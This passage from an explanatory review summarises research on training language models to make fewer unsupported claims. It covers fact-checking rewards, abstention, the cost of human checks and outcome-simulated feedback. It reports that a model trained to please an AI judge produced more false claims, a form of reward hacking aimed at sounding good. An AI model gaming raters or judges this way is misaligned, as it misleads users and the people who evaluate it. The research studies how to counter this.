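| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 |
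| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision but the least popular replies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version that rewarded precision and relevance as their main model. It had no reward for detail but still gave more supported facts than the original model. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the formula, which gives a reply with one correct claim a score of only 0.5 but a reply with 20 correct claims 0.95. Models that only imitated their own most precise replies did say less, and their supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

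After training, the main model made half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, and did slightly better with the judge, much like the invented model D. However, the judge was GPT-4o, and no person checked the claims. The trained model also reasoned before answering, unlike the original, so some of the improvement may have come from taking longer to reply.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A reply scored 1 if a checking model found nothing in it that contradicted documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned before answering. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were unsupported. Its score from an AI judge of general replies only fell from 54.7 to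 53.9, while the score of a copy rewarded for the share of supported claims fell to 42.2.

The model also abstained more often on short questions about obscure facts. Its error rate fell from 71 to 27 percent, and its accuracy fell from about 20 to 18 percent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was as high as before training, so the training had not erased the answers.

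This reward gives a right answer and an abstention the same score of 1. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the trained model informative, and when the researchers made that penalty too weak, replies became short and empty. They also stopped training if the score on any usefulness test fell by more than 10 percent, which partly explains why no score fell far. A developer could use the same safeguard, but the result doesn't show that the reward alone preserves usefulness.

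Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to score higher with an AI judge of overall quality. The share of false claims in the copy's long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. So replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the incentive to sound good unless the judge checks facts.

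Checking facts during training takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids web searches by comparing replies with facts that the original model could already state correctly. The reward depends on whether the reply's claims are true and how many of the relevant facts it includes.

### Better feedback from people

People could check the replies instead, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long reply. They trained on about 4,000 prompts with four replies each, so human checks would have cost about $64,000 and delayed each training step. A reward model trained on a smaller set of checked replies would cost less, but it might miss errors in new replies.

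Giving raters sources and more time should help if they use them to check claims. Hosking and colleagues' study suggests that access alone may not be enough. An AI assistant could reduce the amount of checking by pointing out claims that a document contradicts, so that the rater only has to confirm the contradictions. Correct answers could win most comparisons even if raters missed some errors.

Another option is to delay the rating until the results of the advice are known, unlike in Liang and colleagues' simulated marketplace. *RLHS* (2025) simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the evaluator the outcome before the rating. Across three kinds of consultation, this training served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high. The study included experiments with people as well as simulations, so it is better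 evidence about users than an AI judge's verdict.

However, it measured how well the advice served users, not how many false statements the models made. Outcomes are also hard to simulate when a decision has complex, long-term consequences, and simulation can only reveal errors that eventually affect the user.
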